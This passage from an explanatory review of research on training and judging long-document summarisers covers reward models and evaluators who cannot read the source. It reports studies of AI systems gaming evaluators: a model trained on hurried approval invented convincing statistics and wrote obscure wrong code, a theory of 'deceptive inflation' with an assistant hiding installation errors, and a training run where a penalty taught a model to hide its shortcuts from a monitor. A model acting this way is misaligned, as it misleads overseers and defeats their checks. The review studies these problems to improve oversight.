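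Some smaller models did about as well as larger ones in summaries of fewer than 300 words, but gained little from going beyond about 500. Longer summaries sometimes led to more wrong answers, possibly because they contained contradictions or invented facts. The source texts averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and GPT-5.2 selected the main points. The test can therefore show whether a model emphasises the same points as GPT-5.2, but not whether those are the right points to emphasise.

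### Whether models now match human summaries

In 2023, Pu, Gao and Wan reported that people preferred language models' summaries to human ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Chang and colleagues point out that the source texts in that study were shorter than 10,000 tokens. In a 2024 study of news articles, Tianyi Zhang's team commissioned new summaries from freelance writers, and raters considered the models' summaries about as good as the writers'.

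*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026, with much stronger models. It compared human summaries of 1,820 sources with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and European Union laws. Three raters per source saw the six summaries in random order, without knowing that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria and then ranked all six.

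The human summaries scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human summaries, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The paper argues that this pattern explains the earlier results. Raters who give only one overall preference may choose a fluent summary even though it contains less information.

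Chang's pairs show that an overall preference can hide large differences between criteria. But the explanation fits the new study's results poorly, because its raters also preferred the human summaries overall, ranking them above the models' in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Perhaps the raters gave more weight to content because they had just scored it. A second group that only ranked the summaries would show whether the scoring made a difference.

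The choice of sources and human summaries probably matters at least as much. Many older tests used weak references, such as the news summaries that Stiennon's labelers liked less than an article's first three sentences. A model can beat those without being very good. Length matters too. When AI judges scored summaries of research papers, the human lead changed as the papers got longer:

| Length of paper | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
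|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | +0.18 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Middle third | +0.29 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Longest third | +0.54 | +0.57 | +0.13 |

On this evidence, the models had an advantage in coherence only on the shortest papers. That would help explain why a study of short texts might favour them, though even a long research paper is much shorter than a novel.

The models might also have seen some of the human summaries in training, so the researchers had 81 people write new ones for 120 of the sources, allowing up to two hours per summary. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly for all five kinds of source. For the novels, the lead in informativeness rose from 0.40 to 0.45. The researchers take this as a sign that the main results understate the gap. But the new writers had to meet the same qualification criteria as the raters, which involved scoring sample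 summaries, so they probably knew what the raters were looking for.

Results for faithfulness also depend on what counts as an error. When automatic checkers compared claims only with the source, the models averaged 0.74 on research papers, against 0.69 for people. The human summaries of these papers were news reports for general readers, and their writers had added background that was true but not in the paper. When the checkers could use the web, people scored higher than the models. On the other four kinds of source, people led by about 0.06 even when the checkers used only the source.

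The human lead in informativeness is compatible with Hicke's finding that GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than Wikipedia's plot summaries, because a summary can mention a chapter without saying what matters about it. Both results would make sense if people were better at deciding what to say about each part, though neither study tested this directly. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also found that the models kept more closely to the order of the source, while people reorganised the material more and wrote shorter summaries.

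Of these sources, the novels are the closest to book-length summarisation, and they were also the hardest for raters to assess. The guidelines required raters to check every claim, which could take hours of reading for a single set of summaries. If some raters read only part of a novel, they would have had to judge informativeness largely from how much the summaries seemed to contain.

Some of the gap also depends on the prompt. In a smaller test, the researchers told the models to list a source's main claims and the evidence for them before writing the summary. Human summaries then won 66% of comparisons on informativeness, down from 71%, and 65% on faithfulness, down from 68%. Models released since early 2026 may have narrowed the gap further.

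## Training on what evaluators can see

Raters who do not have time to finish a novel must still choose the better summary of it, and their choices become part of the reward in training. A more accurate reward model does not solve this problem, because it also predicts the raters' mistakes more accurately. Some of the earliest summarisation models trained on human comparisons had the same problem, although their labelers judged only short texts.

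### Summaries that were easy to check

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles of up to 500 tokens. Labelers from Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. After the model had trained on 60,000 of these choices, the labelers preferred its summaries to human ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

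But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for posts and 98% for articles. The researchers called such models "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. The news model began its summaries with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". Even the skill of skipping such labels may not have come from the labelers, since GPT-2 also skipped them before the training.

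Copying had one real advantage. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and counted those that made only statements the source supported:

| Training | Accurate summaries of posts | Accurate summaries of articles |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 6 | 6 |
| Imitating human summaries | 8 | 19 |
| Imitation, then comparisons | 11 | 20 |
| Comparisons only | 26 | 29 |

The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so copying gave the model an easy way to satisfy them. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because it does not account for the labelers' strong preference for copied sentences over human summaries. They suspected that some labelers worked fast by mainly looking for copying, since anyone can quickly see whether a sentence appears in a post.

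Agreement rates offer some evidence that the labelers may have shared a standard that the researchers did not. When choosing one of four summaries for each post in a sample from Reddit, two labelers agreed 46% of the time and two researchers agreed 61% of the time. A labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. However, the 38% figure has a margin of error of five points.

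The news results are weaker evidence of careless checking, because Stiennon's labelers, who were better supervised, also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary.

In 2019, the reward model was trained on new labels continuously, so by the time checks caught a careless labeler, some of that person's answers were already in use. In 2020, Stiennon's team instead collected comparisons in rounds and supervised its labelers more closely. Its labelers then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

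Supervision was closer in 2020, but the policies also started from models that had learned to imitate human summaries. In Ziegler's experiments, starting from an imitation-trained model reduced whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% for posts and from 98% to 30% for articles. The 2020 labelers could also read each post in full, so better instructions were enough to let them judge its summaries well. Someone who hasn't read a novel may be unable to follow the instructions for judging its summary, even if they understand them perfectly.

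### Why hidden flaws survive

Suppose a summary contains a certain flaw with probability f, a labeler notices it with probability q, and noticing it lowers the rating by d. On average, the flaw costs the policy

f × q × d

If finding a flaw would take longer than the labeler has, the chance q that the labeler notices it is close to 0, and the policy gains almost no reward by removing it. If q is larger, the policy can gain reward by making the flaw either less common or less noticeable. Suppose the flaw appears in a fraction f = 0.4 of summaries, q = 0.5, and a noticed flaw lowers the reward by d = 2. The average penalty is then 0.4, and halving either f or q reduces it to 0.2. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more probable, so it reinforces both changes alike, and a change of wording may be easier to find by chance than a better understanding of the source.

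This can lead to three results. One is neglect, in which qualities that labelers can't see stop improving or get worse. A summariser might never learn to keep a clue such as the kitchen clock in the novel about the burned mill, because no labeler notices that it's missing. Another is display, in which the policy gives more of the summary to things that labelers can see, such as polished sentences, exact names or copied phrases. These may be good in themselves, but they take up space. The third is persuasion, in which training makes people more likely to accept something false. Neglect and display can leave people's judgments as accurate as before, so evidence of persuasion has to show that those judgments have become less accurate.

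q depends on effort as well as time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. A labeler who can approve a claim with one click, but must find a passage in the book to reject it, has a similar reason to approve.

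### Arguments that won over evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested for persuasion on tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness. In the main task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters received a question about a passage, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens.

The team hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading just the passage would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, which gave them a reason to try to answer correctly.

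The team trained the model with two reward models. One was specific to the task and had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments for questions like these. The other was general and had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses.

In a separate programming task, ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests on it. A pilot had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

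Training raised approval in all three cases but hardly changed how often the model was right. The table shows percentages before and after training. The false approvals come only from questions the model got wrong both times.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |
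| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one, so the problem was not limited to a few gullible people.

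The model invented evidence before training too, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the inventions were more convincing. In one argument about academic publishing, the model made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The arguments also became more consistent. One argument from before training started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

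The programs changed in a similar way, becoming harder to read after training. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The model's earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

To test whether the reward caused the problem, the team also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or even fell, and false approvals increased much less. On the questions, this reward did not improve the model's arguments. With three minutes to judge, evaluators could barely tell that the model had become better at the task, and they often said they were unsure.

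These are old, small models answering questions or writing code, and the time limits were tight. Each verdict was either right or wrong, whereas labelers judging summaries weigh several criteria. Wen and colleagues expected the effect to extend to other tasks but did not test any.

### What the reward model and the policy could read

A more serious objection is that the reward models never received the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that these models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The policy received a passage cut to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the cut examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually had no way to learn to answer correctly and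 could improve only by becoming more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, and again the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall.

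Wen's team replied in a later version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They defended cutting the passages as common practice and said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people short of time cannot check long texts either. However, the original paper mentions neither choice and presents the set-up as ordinary training.

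The critique changes the likely cause of the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training, and it makes the size of the effect a poor guide to ordinary training. It does not overturn the finding, because Chandna's team did not repeat the human study. The critique affects the programming result less. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut, and the limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

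For summaries of long documents, the most useful experiment is one that neither team ran:

| Policy reads | Reward model reads | Result on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| A short extract (Llama 2) | No passage | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| A short extract (Llama 3.1) | No passage | Accuracy stayed close to chance |
| The whole passage (Llama 3.1) | The whole passage | Accuracy rose to 72% |
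| The whole passage | No passage | Not tested |

The last row describes a current model that reads a whole novel and is then judged by labelers who haven't read it. The model could learn to give correct answers, but its reward would depend on people who can't easily check them. True answers might still be rated higher, because real quotations make better arguments than invented ones. But the model might instead learn that truth doesn't affect its reward.

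### Judging from partial observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe mathematically what happens when labelers see only part of what they judge. Let s be the full situation, such as a summary together with the book, and G(s) its true quality. The labeler has only an observation o, such as the summary and a few pages. From this, the labeler forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that the full situation is s′, and averages the true quality over the possibilities:

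G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Given enough comparisons, a reward model learns G_obs, up to an additive constant, instead of G. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise average G_obs.

The labeler's error can go either way:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

It follows that

G_obs = G + overestimation − underestimation

so a policy can raise its reward by improving true quality, by increasing overestimation or by reducing underestimation. Suppose training settles on a policy whose true quality is below the best possible. That policy must do at least as well as the best one on G_obs, so it has to make up the difference with more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, and they prove that at least one must occur if the same situation always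 produces the same observation.

Suppose a summary of the novel about the burned mill is worth 7 if it is right about who started the fire and 1 if it is wrong. Labelers who haven't read the novel believe that a confident statement has an 80% chance of being true, so they value a summary that confidently says who started the fire at 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8.

| Summary | True quality | Labeler's estimate |
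|---|---|---|
| Says that the culprit is unclear | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Names a culprit, and is right 40% of the time | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Names the right culprit, without quotations | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Names the right culprit, with long quotations | 6.3 | 6.3 |

In the first two rows, the model has read too little to know who started the fire. Admitting this would be better than guessing, but labelers prefer the guess, so training favours deceptive inflation. The last two rows show overjustification. The model knows the answer, and labelers rate its summary higher when it includes long quotations, even though these push out other events and lower the summary's true quality from 7.0 to 6.3.

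Overjustification is a form of display. Deceptive inflation covers persuasion and can also cover neglect, since a policy may leave out events that labelers assume are included and use the space for something they can see. Neither term requires a false statement or an intention to deceive. In Lang and colleagues' example, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages when the installation fails. A user who sees no errors may conclude that the installation worked.

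The argument assumes that labelers don't adjust their beliefs to the policy. If they knew that the model's guesses were right only 40% of the time, they would value a confident guess at 3.4 and choose the honest summary. Lang and colleagues show that the average reward would equal true quality if labelers knew the policy perfectly and reasoned ideally, but consider those conditions unrealistic. Labelers may learn something about how a model behaves as they work, but that behavior changes with every round of training.

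### Choices that people do not recognise

The theory also assumes that each choice comes from a definite belief. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, March 2026) suggests that people hold some of these preferences quite loosely. In its experiment, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen.

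Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and earlier studies had found it with photographs of faces and moral opinions.

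The swap came after the choice, so an ordinary project would have recorded what the person really picked, and the result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The participants also had no side-by-side view when they wrote their explanations, and 40% of them showed some awareness that something was off. The result is more relevant to explanations than to labels. People can use whatever text is in front of them to write a plausible justification for a choice they never made, so asking labelers to justify their choices may not reveal whether they checked the source.

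Wenbin Wu then reversed some of the labels in a public set of preferences to see how unreliable choices would affect a reward model. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine check would probably miss it. He had to reverse about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses.

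Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, but reversing them on the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. People are also likely to guess on close pairs. If labelers without access to the source find most pairs of summaries close, the reward could lose much of its information while its accuracy figures still look acceptable.

With half the labels reversed at random, the preferences contained no information about quality. Using a reward model trained on these preferences to pick the best of up to 64 responses was no better than picking at random. Yet the model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a team watching only those scores would have thought its method was working. The model also favoured longer responses more strongly than one trained on the original labels did.

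AI judges are not clearly more stable. In the same project, nine of fifteen models almost always objected when falsely told they had chosen the other response. But when the user stated a model's choice correctly and pressed it to switch, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

The evaluator can also be an automatic penalty. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The model could avoid some of the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

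Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

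In the terms used earlier, q fell while f rose. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk whenever developers penalise cheating that an automatic monitor detects, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Google's run shows this can happen without a human labeler to persuade. It is weaker evidence of how often people would be fooled, since a reader who examined the solutions instead of the reasoning might still have caught the shortcuts.

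### Whether this happens in long summaries

None of these experiments shows the effect in summaries of long documents. Ziegler's labelers judged short texts, Wen's evaluators judged answers and programs, and Google's model was not summarising. A direct test would train a summariser on the choices of people who had not read the source. Two groups, one that had read the source and one that had not, would then rate summaries the model wrote before and after training. If ratings rose only among those who had not read the source, the model would have learned to please people who couldn't check its work.

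The closest existing evidence, from the OpenAI book project, is partly reassuring. Training on step judgments also improved the large model's summaries according to people who had read the whole books, so judgments based on a limited view can improve true quality. But nobody asked people who had not read the books to rate the same summaries, so the project can't show whether the summaries came to look better than they were.

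More recent models have the strengths and weaknesses one might expect from training on visible qualities. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the best two models beat human writers only on coherence, the one criterion a rater can judge without the source. This is weak evidence for an effect of that training, because language models learn to write fluently from ordinary text before anyone rates their summaries. On the longest research papers, human writers led on coherence too. A labeler would have noticed that without reading the paper, so at least part of the human lead probably comes from the difficulty of long sources rather than from what evaluators could see.

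## Giving evaluators and rewards a wider view

A labeler who has not read the source will miss many of a summary's flaws, so training on the labeler's judgments does little to remove them. To address this, some researchers have given the labeler a helper that has read the source. Others have calculated the reward from checks that cover more of the source than a labeler could.

### Critiques written by a model

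In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary gave a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a king. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game, because the king is Steve from *Minecraft*.

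Labelers wrote example summaries and critiques, and a single model learned to imitate both. The team then tested it on passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Each passage had a summary by the model, an honest one by a labeler, and one in which the same labeler had planted a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Other labelers listed every flaw they could find. Half of them saw eight critiques from the model, and the rest worked without them. They had no time limit but were asked to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

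Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, in roughly the same time.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

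The people who had planted the flaws decided which criticisms were valid. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed when labelers saw the model's critiques, so the critiques did more than make labelers fussier. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, which labelers cannot find by checking a summary's claims one at a time. Most of the extra flaws labelers found were minor, but some were serious.

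The task took people ten minutes at most, so they could check a critique against the passage. With a book, some critiques are easier to check than others. A labeler could quickly confirm that Barack Obama's memoir covers his presidency and that the summary doesn't. Confirming that a summary of the burned-mill novel had missed the meaning of the kitchen clock would take much longer, because the evidence is in two passages far apart. A critic for long documents would have to cite both passages.

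### Flaws a model can recognise but not describe

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could put into words everything it could detect. They had it write two summaries and used two methods to choose the better one:

- The model estimated the probability that each summary had a flaw, and the team kept the one with the lower estimate.
- The model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the team kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

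For summaries, the second method did worse. It also has a person's help, so it should have done at least as well if critiques expressed everything behind the model's estimates. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap was about the same for them.

This suggests that the models detected some flaws without being able to explain them. But the team also raises a less interesting explanation, that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and associate it with weak summaries. On artificial tasks with known answers, the estimates did better on logic puzzles, and the critiques did better on addition and school reading tests.

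A team could show labelers the model's estimate as a warning. That might make them read a short passage more carefully, but it would be little use for a 400-page novel unless the warning also included the page number to check.

### Whether the helper misses the same things

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on critiques written by the same pool of labelers it later helped. If those labelers never noticed a certain kind of flaw, the critic would not have learned to mention it from their examples.

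The benefit of a helper depends on how far its misses overlap with the labeler's. Suppose each misses a flaw with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

When the evaluator and the helper each miss half of the flaws (m = 0.5), the share that both miss is 25% if their misses are unrelated and 40% if the correlation is 0.6. If they always miss the same flaws, the share is 50%, and the helper catches nothing the evaluator missed.

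The planted flaws show that the overlap was not complete. Labelers missed 73% of them alone and 55% with critiques, so the critiques helped them find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed. A critic trained on critiques by colleagues who noticed such things can help a labeler who overlooks something through haste. But labelers also invented the planted flaws, so the test could include only flaws that at least one labeler had thought of, and it cannot measure blind spots that the whole group shares.

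A critic trained on other data might help with those. In *STORYSUMM*, GPT-4's suggestions led people to errors in six summaries that the other two methods had passed. But models also share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove their shared blind spots.

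*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with Jev, a model built to make judgments. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when the researchers warned them about two likely causes. None of these three studies tested critiques of long summaries, but together they suggest that a second model is a weaker check than one might expect from its separate origin.

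### Highlighting the source

A simpler kind of help is to highlight the sentences in the source that seem to support each part of a summary. As mentioned earlier, this did not make labelers more accurate when Krishna and colleagues tried it. The team also tested highlights it had chosen by hand:

| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement between labelers | Seconds per clause | Seconds per clause, first five clauses |
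|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Even the hand-picked highlights did not improve accuracy, so better software would probably not have helped much. Labelers knew the story after the first few clauses and no longer needed directions.

The labelers' comments help explain this. They found highlights useful when a summary was mostly correct or stayed close to the source's wording, because the highlight often led straight to the right sentence. A false clause has no supporting sentence in the source, so the software highlighted something irrelevant, and labelers had to search the source themselves before they could reject the clause. In a test on human-written summaries, the software's top three choices included the right sentence only 61% of the time.

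Highlighting therefore makes it easier to confirm what is true, but not to find what is false or missing. It could even harm training if a labeler accepts a clause because the highlighted sentence contains the same names.

### Debate about a story the judge cannot read

A critic that has read the source could also mislead the labeler. *Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second model that argues for a different answer from the first, and a judge who knows less than either model chooses between the answers.

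Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two copies of a model with access to the story debated for three rounds, each writing up to 150 words per round. They could quote the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. For comparison, the team tried *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

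| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | At least 89% | 93% |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier study with different readers. Even so, people who read a debate of at most 900 words did almost as well as people who had the story. Keeping only the answers these judges were at least 75% sure of raised their accuracy to 94% and still covered 65% of the questions. A team collecting training labels could discard the less confident answers.

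Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one rated most convincing by another model, which also had no access to the story. With a single consultant, this made the judge less accurate. Wen and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they trained a model on hurried people's approval. In debates, the judge became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from better arguments than its opponent did.

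*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves. On questions about similar stories, their win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and judges also became more accurate.

A summary that a labeler reads without the source is rather like a consultant's argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to reveal that evidence. If a summary said that Ruth burned down the mill, the opponent could quote Tomas's letter.

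### Where debate stops helping

This depends on the verified quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The software checks the wording of a quotation but not its context, so a debater could still quote an unreliable narrator as though he were telling the truth, and the other debater would have to notice and explain. When human judges got an answer wrong, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations.

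The questions also suited the method, because Khan and colleagues used only those that every careful reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. The question of which summary gives a better account of a novel often has no answer that every careful reader would agree on, and no single quotation would settle it.

Later results are less impressive. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), model judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. When the source was hidden from them, they also did better with debate than when answering without help. But the margin was too small for the team to count as strong evidence, and judges did worse with debate than when they could read the source.

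In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known technologies. Roughly half of them started with a false belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers, perhaps partly because the debaters had no source text to quote. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

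If debate works mainly by finding the right passage, it should help less when the judge can already see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied that situation with programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. Those judges also checked solutions much less often with a critic present, and tended to treat its opinion as testimony.

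Labelers could make the same mistake, as some did with GPT-4's suggestions in *STORYSUMM*. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit over a single critique. If this holds for summaries, a labeler may need only one good critique with quotations and enough time to check them.

Most of these experiments measured the judge's accuracy and did not train a summariser on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate reduced *reward hacking*, or scoring well without doing the task properly. But its tasks involved solving problems rather than summarising, and Carro and colleagues cite another project in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

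### Separate rewards for separate faults

The other kind of remedy changes how training calculates the reward. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had labelers mark the faulty parts of a model's paragraph-long answers to questions, which it had written using Wikipedia passages. They trained three reward models on these labels. One scored each clause for relevance, repetition and coherence, another each sentence for factual errors, and the third the whole answer for missing information.

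Each score arrives at the end of the part it describes. The reward at token t is

reward(t) = Σ wₖ · Rₖ(segment ending at t) − KL penalty at t

where Rₖ is the score from reward model k, wₖ is its weight, and a model adds nothing at t if none of its segments ends there.

One example is a three-sentence summary of the novel about the mill, with invented weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for faithfulness and 1.0 for coverage. For simplicity, each sentence is a single clause.

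| Sentence | Relevance | Faithfulness | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines learns that Tomas burned down the mill. | +1 | +1 | | 0.8 |
| She shows his letter to Ruth. | +1 | −1 | | −0.2 |
| Ruth discovers the crime and leaves. | +1 | +1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The total is 2.0. Correcting the second sentence to "She burns his letter" would raise it to 3.0. A single score for the whole summary would also rise, but here the deduction comes right after the false sentence, so it doesn't penalise the words of the third sentence.

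Human evaluators found fewer errors in answers from a model trained this way than in answers from a model trained on preferences between whole answers. But the sum can reward padding. Adding "Tomas is Ines's brother" would earn another 0.8. One solution is to give an acceptable sentence 0 instead of +1, so that extra sentences earn nothing by themselves. Then only the coverage score rewards the policy for writing anything, and whoever or whatever assigns that score has to know the whole source. Zeqiu Wu's labelers could read the passages. For a novel, separate rewards would help training assign credit, but they would not help the labeler see what the summary had left out.

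A model that can read the whole source could supply the missing scores, much as Llama did for Song and colleagues. But they averaged Llama's scores, so the results don't show where each fault was.

### Combining the scores

Someone must also decide how to weigh one quality against another. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares several rewards for long answers. The simplest, like the minimum of the claim scores, is 1 only if the source supports every sentence, so it favours answers that say very little. Others add credit for covering points on a list.

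Suppose summary A makes no unsupported statements but covers only 2 of 10 important points, while summary B covers 9 and has one unsupported sentence.

| Rule | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Support × coverage | 0.2 | 0 |
| Support + coverage | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Support + 2 × coverage | 1.4 | 1.8 |

B earns nothing for its coverage under the first rule and wins despite its error under the last. Many readers would prefer B if the error were trivial, and A if it concerned who burned down the mill. None of the three rules can distinguish these cases unless the support score also reflects how serious an error is.

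Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMLDSum-LLM*, trained summarisers for illustrated documents of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens with the reward

0.5 × keywords + 0.2 × images + 0.15 × ROUGE + 0.15 × length control

The keyword score compares the summary's keywords with the source's, and the image score compares the summary's text with captions of the pictures. Fixed rules calculate all four parts, which takes little compute and makes the reward predictable. But if a policy raised its keyword score by 0.2 by stuffing the summary with names, its reward would rise by 0.10, and its ROUGE score would have to fall by more than 0.66 to cancel that gain.

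The team guarded against this by keeping two measures out of the reward: ratings by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a comparison of factual claims with those in a reference summary. If the reward rose while these stayed flat, the policy would probably be gaming it. The team reports that coverage of key information improved. Keeping the measures separate is a sensible precaution, but the reference summaries may themselves be incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them by summarising pieces of about 3,000 tokens and merging the results with an outline of the document, so they would miss any theme lost in that process.

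### Rubrics

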